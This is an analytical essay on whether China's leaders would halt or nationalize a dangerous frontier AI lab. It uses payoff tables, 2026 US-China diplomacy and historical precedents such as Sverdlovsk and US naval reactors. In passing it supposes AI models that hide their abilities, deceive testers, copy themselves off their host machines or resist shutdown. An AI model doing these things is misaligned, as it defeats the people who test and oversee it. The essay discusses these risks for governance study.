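A Chinese leader who learns that a model may be dangerous will also hear that American labs are still working. In the earlier formula, a stop was worth ordering when q × L > C, where C was the cost of stopping. C may be small for one lab, but for all frontier development it depends largely on what Washington does, which Beijing can't control.

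### The choice as a game

Suppose China and the United States each choose either to halt frontier development or to continue. Each government counts its own gains and losses in points, and all the numbers are invented:

- Each country that continues creates a 6% chance of a disaster that would cost both governments 100 points, so it adds an expected loss of 6 points to each side.
- A government that halts alone loses 10 points by falling behind.
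- A government that continues alone gains 4 points from its lead.

The harm of falling behind outweighs the benefit of a lead because leaders usually fear being vulnerable to a rival more than they value an advantage over one. The table lists China's result first, then the American result.

| | United States halts | United States continues |
|---|---|---|
| **China halts** | 0, 0 | −16, −2 |
| **China continues** | −2, −16 | −12, −12 |

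Beijing does better by halting if it expects Washington to halt (a payoff of 0 rather than −2), and by continuing if it expects Washington to continue (−12 rather than −16). Both governments would rather halt together, but neither wants to halt alone, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

The answer changes with what Chinese leaders believe about the size of the risk:

| Chance of disaster from each country that continues | China's best choice |
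|---|---|
| Under 4% | Continue, whatever the United States does |
| 4% to 10% | Do what the United States does |
| Over 10% | Halt, whatever the United States does |

In the top row, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a 2% risk, for example, both governments would still be better off if both halted, but each gains by continuing no matter what the other does.

The decision also depends on how much a disaster would hurt the party, because the 100 points are the party's own loss, not the world's. If leaders expected a disaster to hurt mostly foreigners, or thought they could get through it, they might count the loss as 30 points. They would then continue at a 6% risk, and would halt alone only if the risk passed 33%. If they thought a disaster would end party rule and counted it as 500 points, they would halt alone at just over 2%. The party's interest in control therefore makes a halt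 much more likely, but mainly when a disaster would threaten that control.

Finally, leaders have to guess whether the other side would stop too. If h is the chance that the United States halts, then at a 6% risk China does better by halting when

−16(1 − h) > −2h − 12(1 − h), or h > 2/3

So Beijing would need to believe the United States was about twice as likely to halt as to continue. That is a lot of trust to place in a rival, especially one whose data centers it can't inspect.

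The game simplifies the decision by treating each government as a single person who chooses once and by assuming that both countries' labs are equally dangerous. After the test escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Chinese leaders may think most of the danger comes from American labs. If so, they would see little benefit in halting Chinese ones.

### How Beijing ranks development and safety

China's official documents generally put development first but allow for exceptions. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for equal weight on development and security, then names promoting AI innovation as the "first priority". The same sentence makes preventing and defusing safety risks the starting point and goal of governance. Under the framework's first principle, regulators should be tolerant of AI research and allow room for mistakes, but act promptly against risks to the public, national security, and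 human survival and development.

"Prompt measures" could mean anything from a better filter to a national halt, and the framework doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything. The principles don't specify what should happen if protecting human survival required giving up the first priority for a year. They do call for work on shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests the drafters would prefer not to answer that question for China alone.

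TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because another country could use them to cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. An official who takes the list literally therefore has safety reasons to continue development as well as to stop it. A common saying in party circles, which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used as a title, expresses the same idea: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

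China's funding and political priorities both favor continued AI development. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the country's latest Five-Year Plan makes AI adoption one of its main development strategies. Wang notes that in 2025 Xi told the government to mobilize national resources to spread AI through the economy faster. A halt would interrupt plans that thousands of officials now have to carry out.

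### Beijing's reaction to calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that developers slow frontier AI development to allow more time for safety. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later endorsed it. But Amodei also wanted Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese labs that allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones. He also aimed to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible.

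Chinese officials and state media rejected the proposal within two days. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a businessman's blog post as though it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers the Global Times quoted, made a better objection. He said Amodei admits that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet asks for restrictions meant to slow China down.

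Rejecting Amodei's proposal would not by itself show that Beijing would never halt. He proposed that both countries slow down while the United States kept its lead and China remained short of chips. Suppose that, in the game, being frozen in second place lowers China's payoff by 3 points. A joint halt would then be worth −3 to China instead of 0, while continuing alone would still be worth −2, so China would continue even if it were certain that the United States would halt. A government willing to halt on equal terms would therefore refuse this offer, as would one unwilling to halt on any terms.

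An agreement for both countries to stop at the same level of AI ability would suit China better than an immediate halt, because American labs would probably reach the limit first. Beijing's answer to such an offer would be more informative.

The same Global Times editorial agreed in part about the danger, warning that excluding China from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI safety policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. But Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a core sovereign capability and has spent years narrowing the gap.

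People inside the labs reason in a similar way. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialized programming skills within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". One engineer's worries about his job tell us little about the Politburo, but he is describing the bottom-right corner of the table, where both sides continue and nobody likes the result. Amodei faces the same problem on the American side. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

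### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Their agreements require both governments to talk and set up a way to exchange warnings, but nothing they have published requires either government to stop a model.

In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails". Wang calls this one of the summit's few concrete results, but adds that it was unclear how the cooperation would work. It was evidently at an early stage. Before talks planned for September, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

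The September summit in Washington produced two more definite promises. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI incidents. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

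The third meeting took place on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Thorbecke found one line about AI in the official Chinese account. It calls on the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination", prevent AI's security risks, and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

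The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This position is broader than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it would not affect a company training a dangerous model for civilian customers.

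This gives Chinese leaders little reason to expect an American halt. In September, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Beijing takes him at his word, its estimate of h must be far below two-thirds.

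The incident channel might still help in a crisis, because evidence shared through it could change both sides' estimates of the risk. If Chinese testers found a danger that American models probably shared, and sent Washington enough detail to reproduce it, American leaders might become more willing to halt. That would make halting more attractive to China too. But Beijing would have to reveal a weakness in its best model, and Washington might suspect a trick to slow American development. The warning would be more convincing if the two sides already knew each other's test methods. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do, the exchange may be more useful than the guardrails.

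Chinese guidelines from October 2026 warn against blind investment in AI. Officials normally use "blind investment" to mean duplicated projects that waste public money. Xi complained about these in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Local officials have to take such guidance seriously, so some may cancel a data center that would have stood half empty. But the guidelines give nobody a reason to stop a leading lab, and they might even help the leading labs by leaving them more chips and money.

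### Why a halt is least likely when China is behind

Chinese leaders have loosened and tightened their control of technology companies before. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan found that Beijing uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. Economic conditions usually reinforce this pattern.

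From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders thought the country was still catching up, and they invested heavily and regulated very little. By 2020 they were more confident. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed the country had largely caught up with the United States. The economy grew 8.4% in 2021, so the government could absorb the economic damage from its crackdown on technology companies.

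ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. China's economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. In this setting, the CAC replaced its strict draft rules for generative AI, which would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, with much softer ones in 2023.

Since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Chinese leaders have been confident about AI again while the economy has stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan say these two conditions had not coincided since 2017, and they don't predict which will influence policy more. They report some tightening at DeepSeek, where provincial officials reportedly screened investors and some employees gave up their passports. These measures protected a valuable company's secrets but didn't slow its research.

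The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only a handful of periods, and in most of them confidence and the economy moved together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Singer and Sheehan also write about regulation in general, not about halting frontier AI. Still, if leaders treat a halt as they have treated other controls, they would be least willing to order one when China is behind. The game leads to the same conclusion, because a country that is behind has more to lose from another delay, and a joint halt might leave it permanently in second place.

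Beijing's unwillingness to halt development while China is behind is unfortunate, because trailing companies are also under the most pressure to skip safety tests. Trailing labs usually have less capable models, which lowers the risk somewhat. If a danger appears only in the most advanced models, American labs will probably meet it first, and Beijing can learn from what happens to them. But a model doesn't have to be the world's best to help someone make a pathogen. A Chinese lab could reach the necessary level of skill a few months after an American one, with fewer people checking its models.

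Kimi K3's hacking results suggest that China is now behind the United States, and a country is least likely to halt development when it is behind. But the decision depends on how China's leaders see the gap, and they may be more confident than the test scores justify.

### Stopping one company and stopping everyone

Most precedents for forceful action involve individual companies. Halting one reckless lab slows the national effort very little, since its rivals can hire its engineers and rent its chips. Suppose China would lose 10 points by halting all development alone, but only 1 by closing one of nine similar companies. If that company's work carries a 6% chance of the 100-point disaster, closing it avoids an expected loss of 6 points and gives up only 1, whatever the United States does. On these numbers, leaders would act at any risk above 1%.

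According to the Washington Examiner, the Trump administration pressured Anthropic in 2026 to disable worldwide access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China. Trump believes that whoever wins AI wins everything, yet his administration was willing to restrict a leading American company. Chinese leaders would presumably be willing to restrict a Chinese one. Beijing's treatment of Ant, Didi and Manus supports this, although none of those cases involved a dangerous model.

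China's nuclear freeze of 2011 is the closest thing to a precedent for halting a whole industry. But China wasn't racing anyone to build reactors, so its leaders didn't have to worry that the United States would gain a decisive lead during the 19-month freeze.

Closing only the reckless company is a less reassuring option than it looks, for two reasons. The company might be China's best, in which case China would lose far more than 1 point and competitors could not easily replace it. The danger might also extend beyond one company. If a model learned to hide its abilities because of a training method that every lab uses, closing the lab that happened to be caught would leave the same problem everywhere else. Officials would still have a strong incentive to blame that lab's managers, because they can fix bad management without slowing the country down. Someone would have to show them that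 the method was at fault, and the people best able to show this are employed by the labs that would then have to stop.

### What would separate willingness from talk

A government that would never halt can still promise to keep AI under human control, so the promise tells us almost nothing. Useful evidence would be something that such a government would be unlikely to do. For example, suppose an observer starts with a 20% belief that Beijing would really halt frontier development if the danger were serious. In a given year, a willing government might have a 30% chance of halting a major training run while American labs continued, and an unwilling one a 2% chance. If Beijing did it, the observer's belief should rise to about 79%:

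(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.79

If the year passed without such a halt, the belief should fall only to about 15%, because even a willing government would often have no reason to order one.

A halt at a minor company would be much weaker evidence, since China would lose so little. It would be more convincing if Beijing stopped a leading lab shortly after an American company had released a better model, or made several labs give up the same promising technique, because leaders would then be accepting the competitive loss they are supposed to fear.

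Observers could look for evidence, even before an emergency, that Beijing would be willing to halt. Beijing could use the incident channel to report a Chinese accident before foreigners found out about it, or offer to let foreign inspectors confirm that a data center was idle in return for the same access in the United States. Offering inspections would be difficult for a government that worries so much about its secrets. Mutual inspections would also address the two-thirds problem, because each side could see whether the other had stopped.

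The AI law that officials have promised will be another indication of whether leaders would halt development. It could set a level of ability at which training must stop, name the agency that gives the order, and apply even if no other country has a similar rule. Whether such a rule survived would matter more than its wording. The CAC's strict draft of 2023 lasted about three months once Chinese companies had fallen behind, so a rule still in force a year after the next American breakthrough would be much better evidence than anything Xi and Trump have said together.

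## What a state takeover would do to safety

Chinese leaders who would not halt a dangerous model, for fear of falling behind the United States, might still be willing to take it over. A takeover changes who is in charge but keeps the model's capabilities, which a halt would give up. In the earlier game, a government that halted alone lost 10 points by falling behind, and a takeover would avoid most of that loss. The state may therefore be most tempted to seize a lab when fear of falling behind makes it unwilling to halt the lab's model.

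### Why an alarmed government might keep the model

Test results that show a model is dangerous often show that it is useful too. A government that fears a rival's model because it can break into a power company's network would value having such a model itself. If Beijing deleted the only Chinese model with that ability, it would have nothing comparable to the American ones.

Something similar has already happened in the United States without a takeover. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking ability. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency, which handles American electronic spying, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The alarm led to restricted access, apparently with a spy agency among the users, rather than a shutdown.

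If the worry is that criminals will misuse the model, keeping it but moving it to a guarded facility could be a sensible response, because that takes it away from them. But in a loss-of-control crisis, the model itself is the hazard, and it would keep running under new managers. Officials could easily confuse the two crises, because security agencies already know how to think about keeping a weapon out of the wrong hands.

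A state can take over an AI company without changing who owns it. The Cairo Review focuses instead on who holds the model, who may release it, who has access and who makes the final decisions. It argues that Beijing has so many ways to steer a private lab that it would seldom need to seize one. It predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, a stronger party presence in the company, compulsory government access, control over computing power, limits on foreign use and direct instructions.

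It also lists five situations that might lead Beijing to go further:

- A lab becomes indispensable but resists state guidance.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident.
- War or another acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies with different priorities.
- Labs rely on foreign computing power or capital to a degree that Beijing won't accept.

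Only one of these scenarios is an accident, and even that one includes politically sensitive information spreading out of control. So a takeover might well happen when nobody in Beijing is thinking much about safety.

### What would change inside the lab

The new managers would decide what the model is for. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over this question in early 2026, because Anthropic refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A Chinese company has much less room to refuse. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to say no when the party asks. A takeover would therefore do little to reduce a company's power to refuse, but it would change the lab's everyday work. A company that sells to the public wants its model to refuse requests for malware,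 whereas a military hacking unit would want those refusals removed.

Fewer people would see the test results. Concordia AI was able to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and publish its poor results on shutdown because the model was open to the public. A state programme could classify the same results, and engineers at other labs would not learn that their own models might have the problem. But secrecy could help testers, because people with security clearance can try real attack methods that nobody should publish. Remler wants the US Department of Energy to set up a classified programme of this kind to test Chinese models.

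Outside researchers would probably lose all access. If the state kept a model for itself, the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 could not test it, and a Chinese university would need permission.

Staff would find it harder to leave. Under China's law on state secrets, people in classified posts need approval to travel abroad, and the state restricts where they can work for a period after they quit. An engineer could still raise a safety problem with a supervisor, but could no longer join a rival lab the next month, and describing the problem in public could be a crime.

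The weights would probably be safer from theft. The state could keep them on computers with no internet connection, behind armed guards, and a disconnected model would also have more trouble copying itself elsewhere. This may be the biggest safety gain a takeover offers, but it would shrink as soon as the model was deployed, since military use would require copies in many places.

### Signs of securitization in China

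Securitization means treating AI mainly as a matter of national security, which brings secrecy and state direction. China shows signs of it, but some are much easier to confirm than others.

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, put political security first among six AI risks in an essay published on September 13, 2026, in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarizes the other five. Chen warns that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, helps foreign spies collect Chinese data, and is changing how armies fight. He also says that AI develops faster than laws and ethical rules, and that some countries use national security as an excuse to keep advanced technology from others. The Straits Times reports that Chen names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's critical infrastructure.

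None of the six dangers on Chen's list is a model that escapes its operators. He comes closest in the passage on social governance, where he mentions opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. He presumably knows that a model could escape, since the CAC's frameworks describe that danger. But someone who worked through his list in order would guard against foreign enemies first and see a powerful Chinese model mostly as protection.

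Chen's remedies are more useful for safety than his list of risks. Chen, the minister in charge of China's spies, wants stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning, and laws that cover research and development as well as use. Such laws could end the exemption for models that stay inside a lab. He also wants the labs to succeed. He calls AI a strategic industry and wants to mobilize resources nationwide, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline, according to a translation by Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

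The evidence on foreign access and funding is weaker. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had discussed curbing overseas access to Chinese models and limiting who can fund AI startups, but it did not report a decision. The government has since leaned toward allowing access, with draft export rules in October that would make licenses for open-source releases nearly automatic. On funding, it seems to have gone beyond talks. After Meta bought Manus, Beijing took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

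China's travel rules are public, but how officials apply them to AI staff is not. *《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行* (孙 and 李, 2026), a notice from the state news agency, confirms that the State Council's 19 articles on leaving and entering the country took effect on September 15. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that officials can now bar people from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security". In the same article, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from actual cases.

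*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) relays Bloomberg reports based on unnamed sources. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. In September, it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for a short holiday. Travel isn't completely banned, and it is unclear whether every family faces the same rule. The reports are plausible because China has long had similar limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state companies. If they are right, the state has begun to treat some private employees like people in its weapons programmes.

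Travel limits help in a crisis, because the people who know how to stop a model are more likely to be in the country. But they also cut Chinese engineers off from foreign colleagues who have run into the same problems. Bloomberg says the policy may force researchers with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

There is also evidence that China is not heading for a secret state project. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI, Xinhua reports. He was criticizing American restrictions, but it would be a little awkward for him to stretch the concept openly at home. The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, unlike some American ones. Remler stresses that the party can demand such work whenever it likes. Both can be true,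 in which case a takeover would change Chinese labs more than Remler's account of the party's existing power suggests.

### The case for a takeover

The most obvious benefit is fewer labs. Suppose nine similar companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

If the state merged the companies into one programme, the country would be slightly better off even if that programme were eight times as dangerous as a single company. The companies would no longer race to launch first, and a single team could take as long as it needed over a test.

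This works only if the state takes over all nine labs. If it seized one and left the other eight competing, their share of the risk would still be about 15%, and they might hurry even more to avoid being next. A merged programme would have all nine companies' chips, so it could build a more powerful model sooner. Whether it sped up or slowed down would depend on the state's orders.

A takeover would help most with the later steps of a response. A programme director who reports to a central commission doesn't have to go through a city government that wants to protect its favorite company. One authority could stop every run and would know where all the copies were. Beijing could also make a more credible promise to Washington, because a government that runs China's only frontier lab can agree to a limit and be sure that no Chinese company will break it.

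### The case against

A takeover would probably damage the earlier steps. In a secret programme, fewer people look for faults, and those who find one can tell fewer others. Military aims also add a deadline that the safety staff don't control. Remler describes the Chinese military's interest in AI that speeds up wartime decisions and might shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. A commander who thinks the American version is nearly ready has the same reason to skip a test as a company facing a rival's launch, and can also justify skipping it as patriotic.

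The state would also be judging the safety of its own model. Regulators lose little by rejecting a private company's model. But once the state uses a model to find foreign spies or guide missiles, the people who decide whether it is safe work for the people who rely on it. Most test results are ambiguous, and even honest evaluators would have many reasons to interpret them favorably.

An earlier invented example put the chance of a successful response at about 14%, from 0.3 for noticing, 0.7 for reporting, 0.7 for deciding and 0.95 for carrying out the stop. Suppose a takeover raises reporting to 0.9 and enforcement to 0.99. If nothing else changes, the response succeeds about 19% of the time. But if good testers leave and noticing falls to 0.2, and if leaders who have come to depend on the model are less willing to stop it, so that deciding falls to 0.5, the figure is

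0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.09

A takeover would give the state more control over the lab but lower its chance of stopping a disaster. The numbers behind this are guesses, and someone who expects a state programme to attract better testers would conclude that a takeover raises that chance.

A nationalized lab could also lose its best researchers, slow down and fall behind, according to the Cairo Review. Chinese leaders would not welcome that, though someone worried only about safety might. A programme that has fallen behind is also under more pressure to take risks.

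### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted south. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and nobody recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek heard this from colleagues and did not witness it, but such a simple mistake is plausible.

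The authorities blamed tainted meat. Health workers confiscated meat and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, while the doctors treating the sick did not know that the army had released spores into the air. Many victims fell ill more than a week after the leak, so a prompt warning and antibiotics for the districts downwind would probably have saved a good number of them.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. The meat story persuaded a number of Western scientists, including, for a while, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* that showed most of the victims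 in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

The Soviet government was also secretive about Chernobyl, but fallout detected at a Swedish power plant exposed the accident within days. The government kept up its cover story about Sverdlovsk for 13 years. An accident inside a closed AI programme could be more like Sverdlovsk, because a model that deceived its testers or got onto a military network would not produce fallout that other countries could detect.

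The Soviet Union had a special reason to lie, because it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. A Chinese AI programme would break no treaty, so its managers would have less to hide. But they would still have a reason to hide accidents from foreign rivals, and probably from their own superiors.

### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955, when the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power. It keeps the designs secret, and it built most of the fleet during an arms race. The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. This record comes mostly from the Navy itself, but American nuclear ships visit foreign ports where other governments measure the radiation,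 so a serious leak would have been hard to conceal for decades.

The Soviet navy used the same basic technology and was just as secretive, but had a much worse safety record. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight of the crew within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten people. So something other than secrecy and military aims must explain the difference.

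Much of the credit goes to Naval Reactors, the office that Admiral Hyman Rickover ran from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982. It is the internal technical authority on everything to do with the reactors, from design and crew training to fuel disposal. Its representatives in shipyards and laboratories report to its headquarters, not to the local manager. Captains wrote directly to Rickover about problems with their reactors. The director is a four-star admiral with posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and normally serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in a job. An admiral who wants a ship at sea can't simply overrule the office on whether its reactor is safe.

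Naval Reactors also wants nuclear ships to exist. Rickover promoted them relentlessly, so he was not a neutral judge. But he had good reason to fear even a small accident, because Congress could have cut the programme's funding and foreign ports could have turned the ships away. People outside the programme could punish it for a failure even though they couldn't see the designs.

### What China would have to copy

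To resemble the Navy's programme, a Chinese state AI programme would need an office with the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, even if the generals objected. The office's inspectors would have to work inside every site and report only to the office. Engineers would have to report small faults routinely without suffering for it. The director would need enough job security to keep delivering bad news for years.

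Job security for the head of the office may be the hardest part to copy. The Navy twice passed Rickover over for promotion and would have had to retire him in 1953 if Congress had not intervened. China has no legislature that would protect an official against the leadership's wishes. But the office would need independence only from the people running the programme, not from the Politburo, and a powerful patron in Beijing could provide that while he or she stayed in power.

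China has had a nuclear safety regulator since 1984, and by official accounts its power reactors have never had an event at level 2 or above on the seven-level international scale. That is decent evidence that the Chinese state can run a technical safety authority when its leaders want one. But the regulator had outside help, because China bought many of its early reactors from abroad and let international teams inspect them. A secret AI programme would get no international inspections.

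AI is also less well understood than reactors were. Rickover's engineers could calculate how a core would behave when a control rod moved, and they built variations on one basic design for decades. Nobody can yet do that kind of calculation for a frontier model, and labs replace their models every few months. Without reliable tests, an office with Rickover's powers could reject a model but would have little basis for deciding which ones to reject.

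China might be able to staff such an office without people trained in company safety work if it started early enough. Rickover, who was not a nuclear physicist, took a small group of naval officers to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 to learn from scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, and *Nautilus* sailed less than nine years later. So capable outsiders can learn the work if they have good teachers and several years. China has some teachers at places like Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan, but trainees would also need to practice on frontier models while the models are being trained, which currently happens inside the companies.

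In an emergency, the state would have no time to build up its own safety work and would have to rely on what the lab had already done. If it seized a lab with a good safety team, it would get the team, its tests and its records of how earlier versions behaved, provided the staff were willing to stay and speak frankly to their new employers. If the lab had never done safety work, the state would get the model weights, the computers and a group of engineers who had not studied the model's risks.
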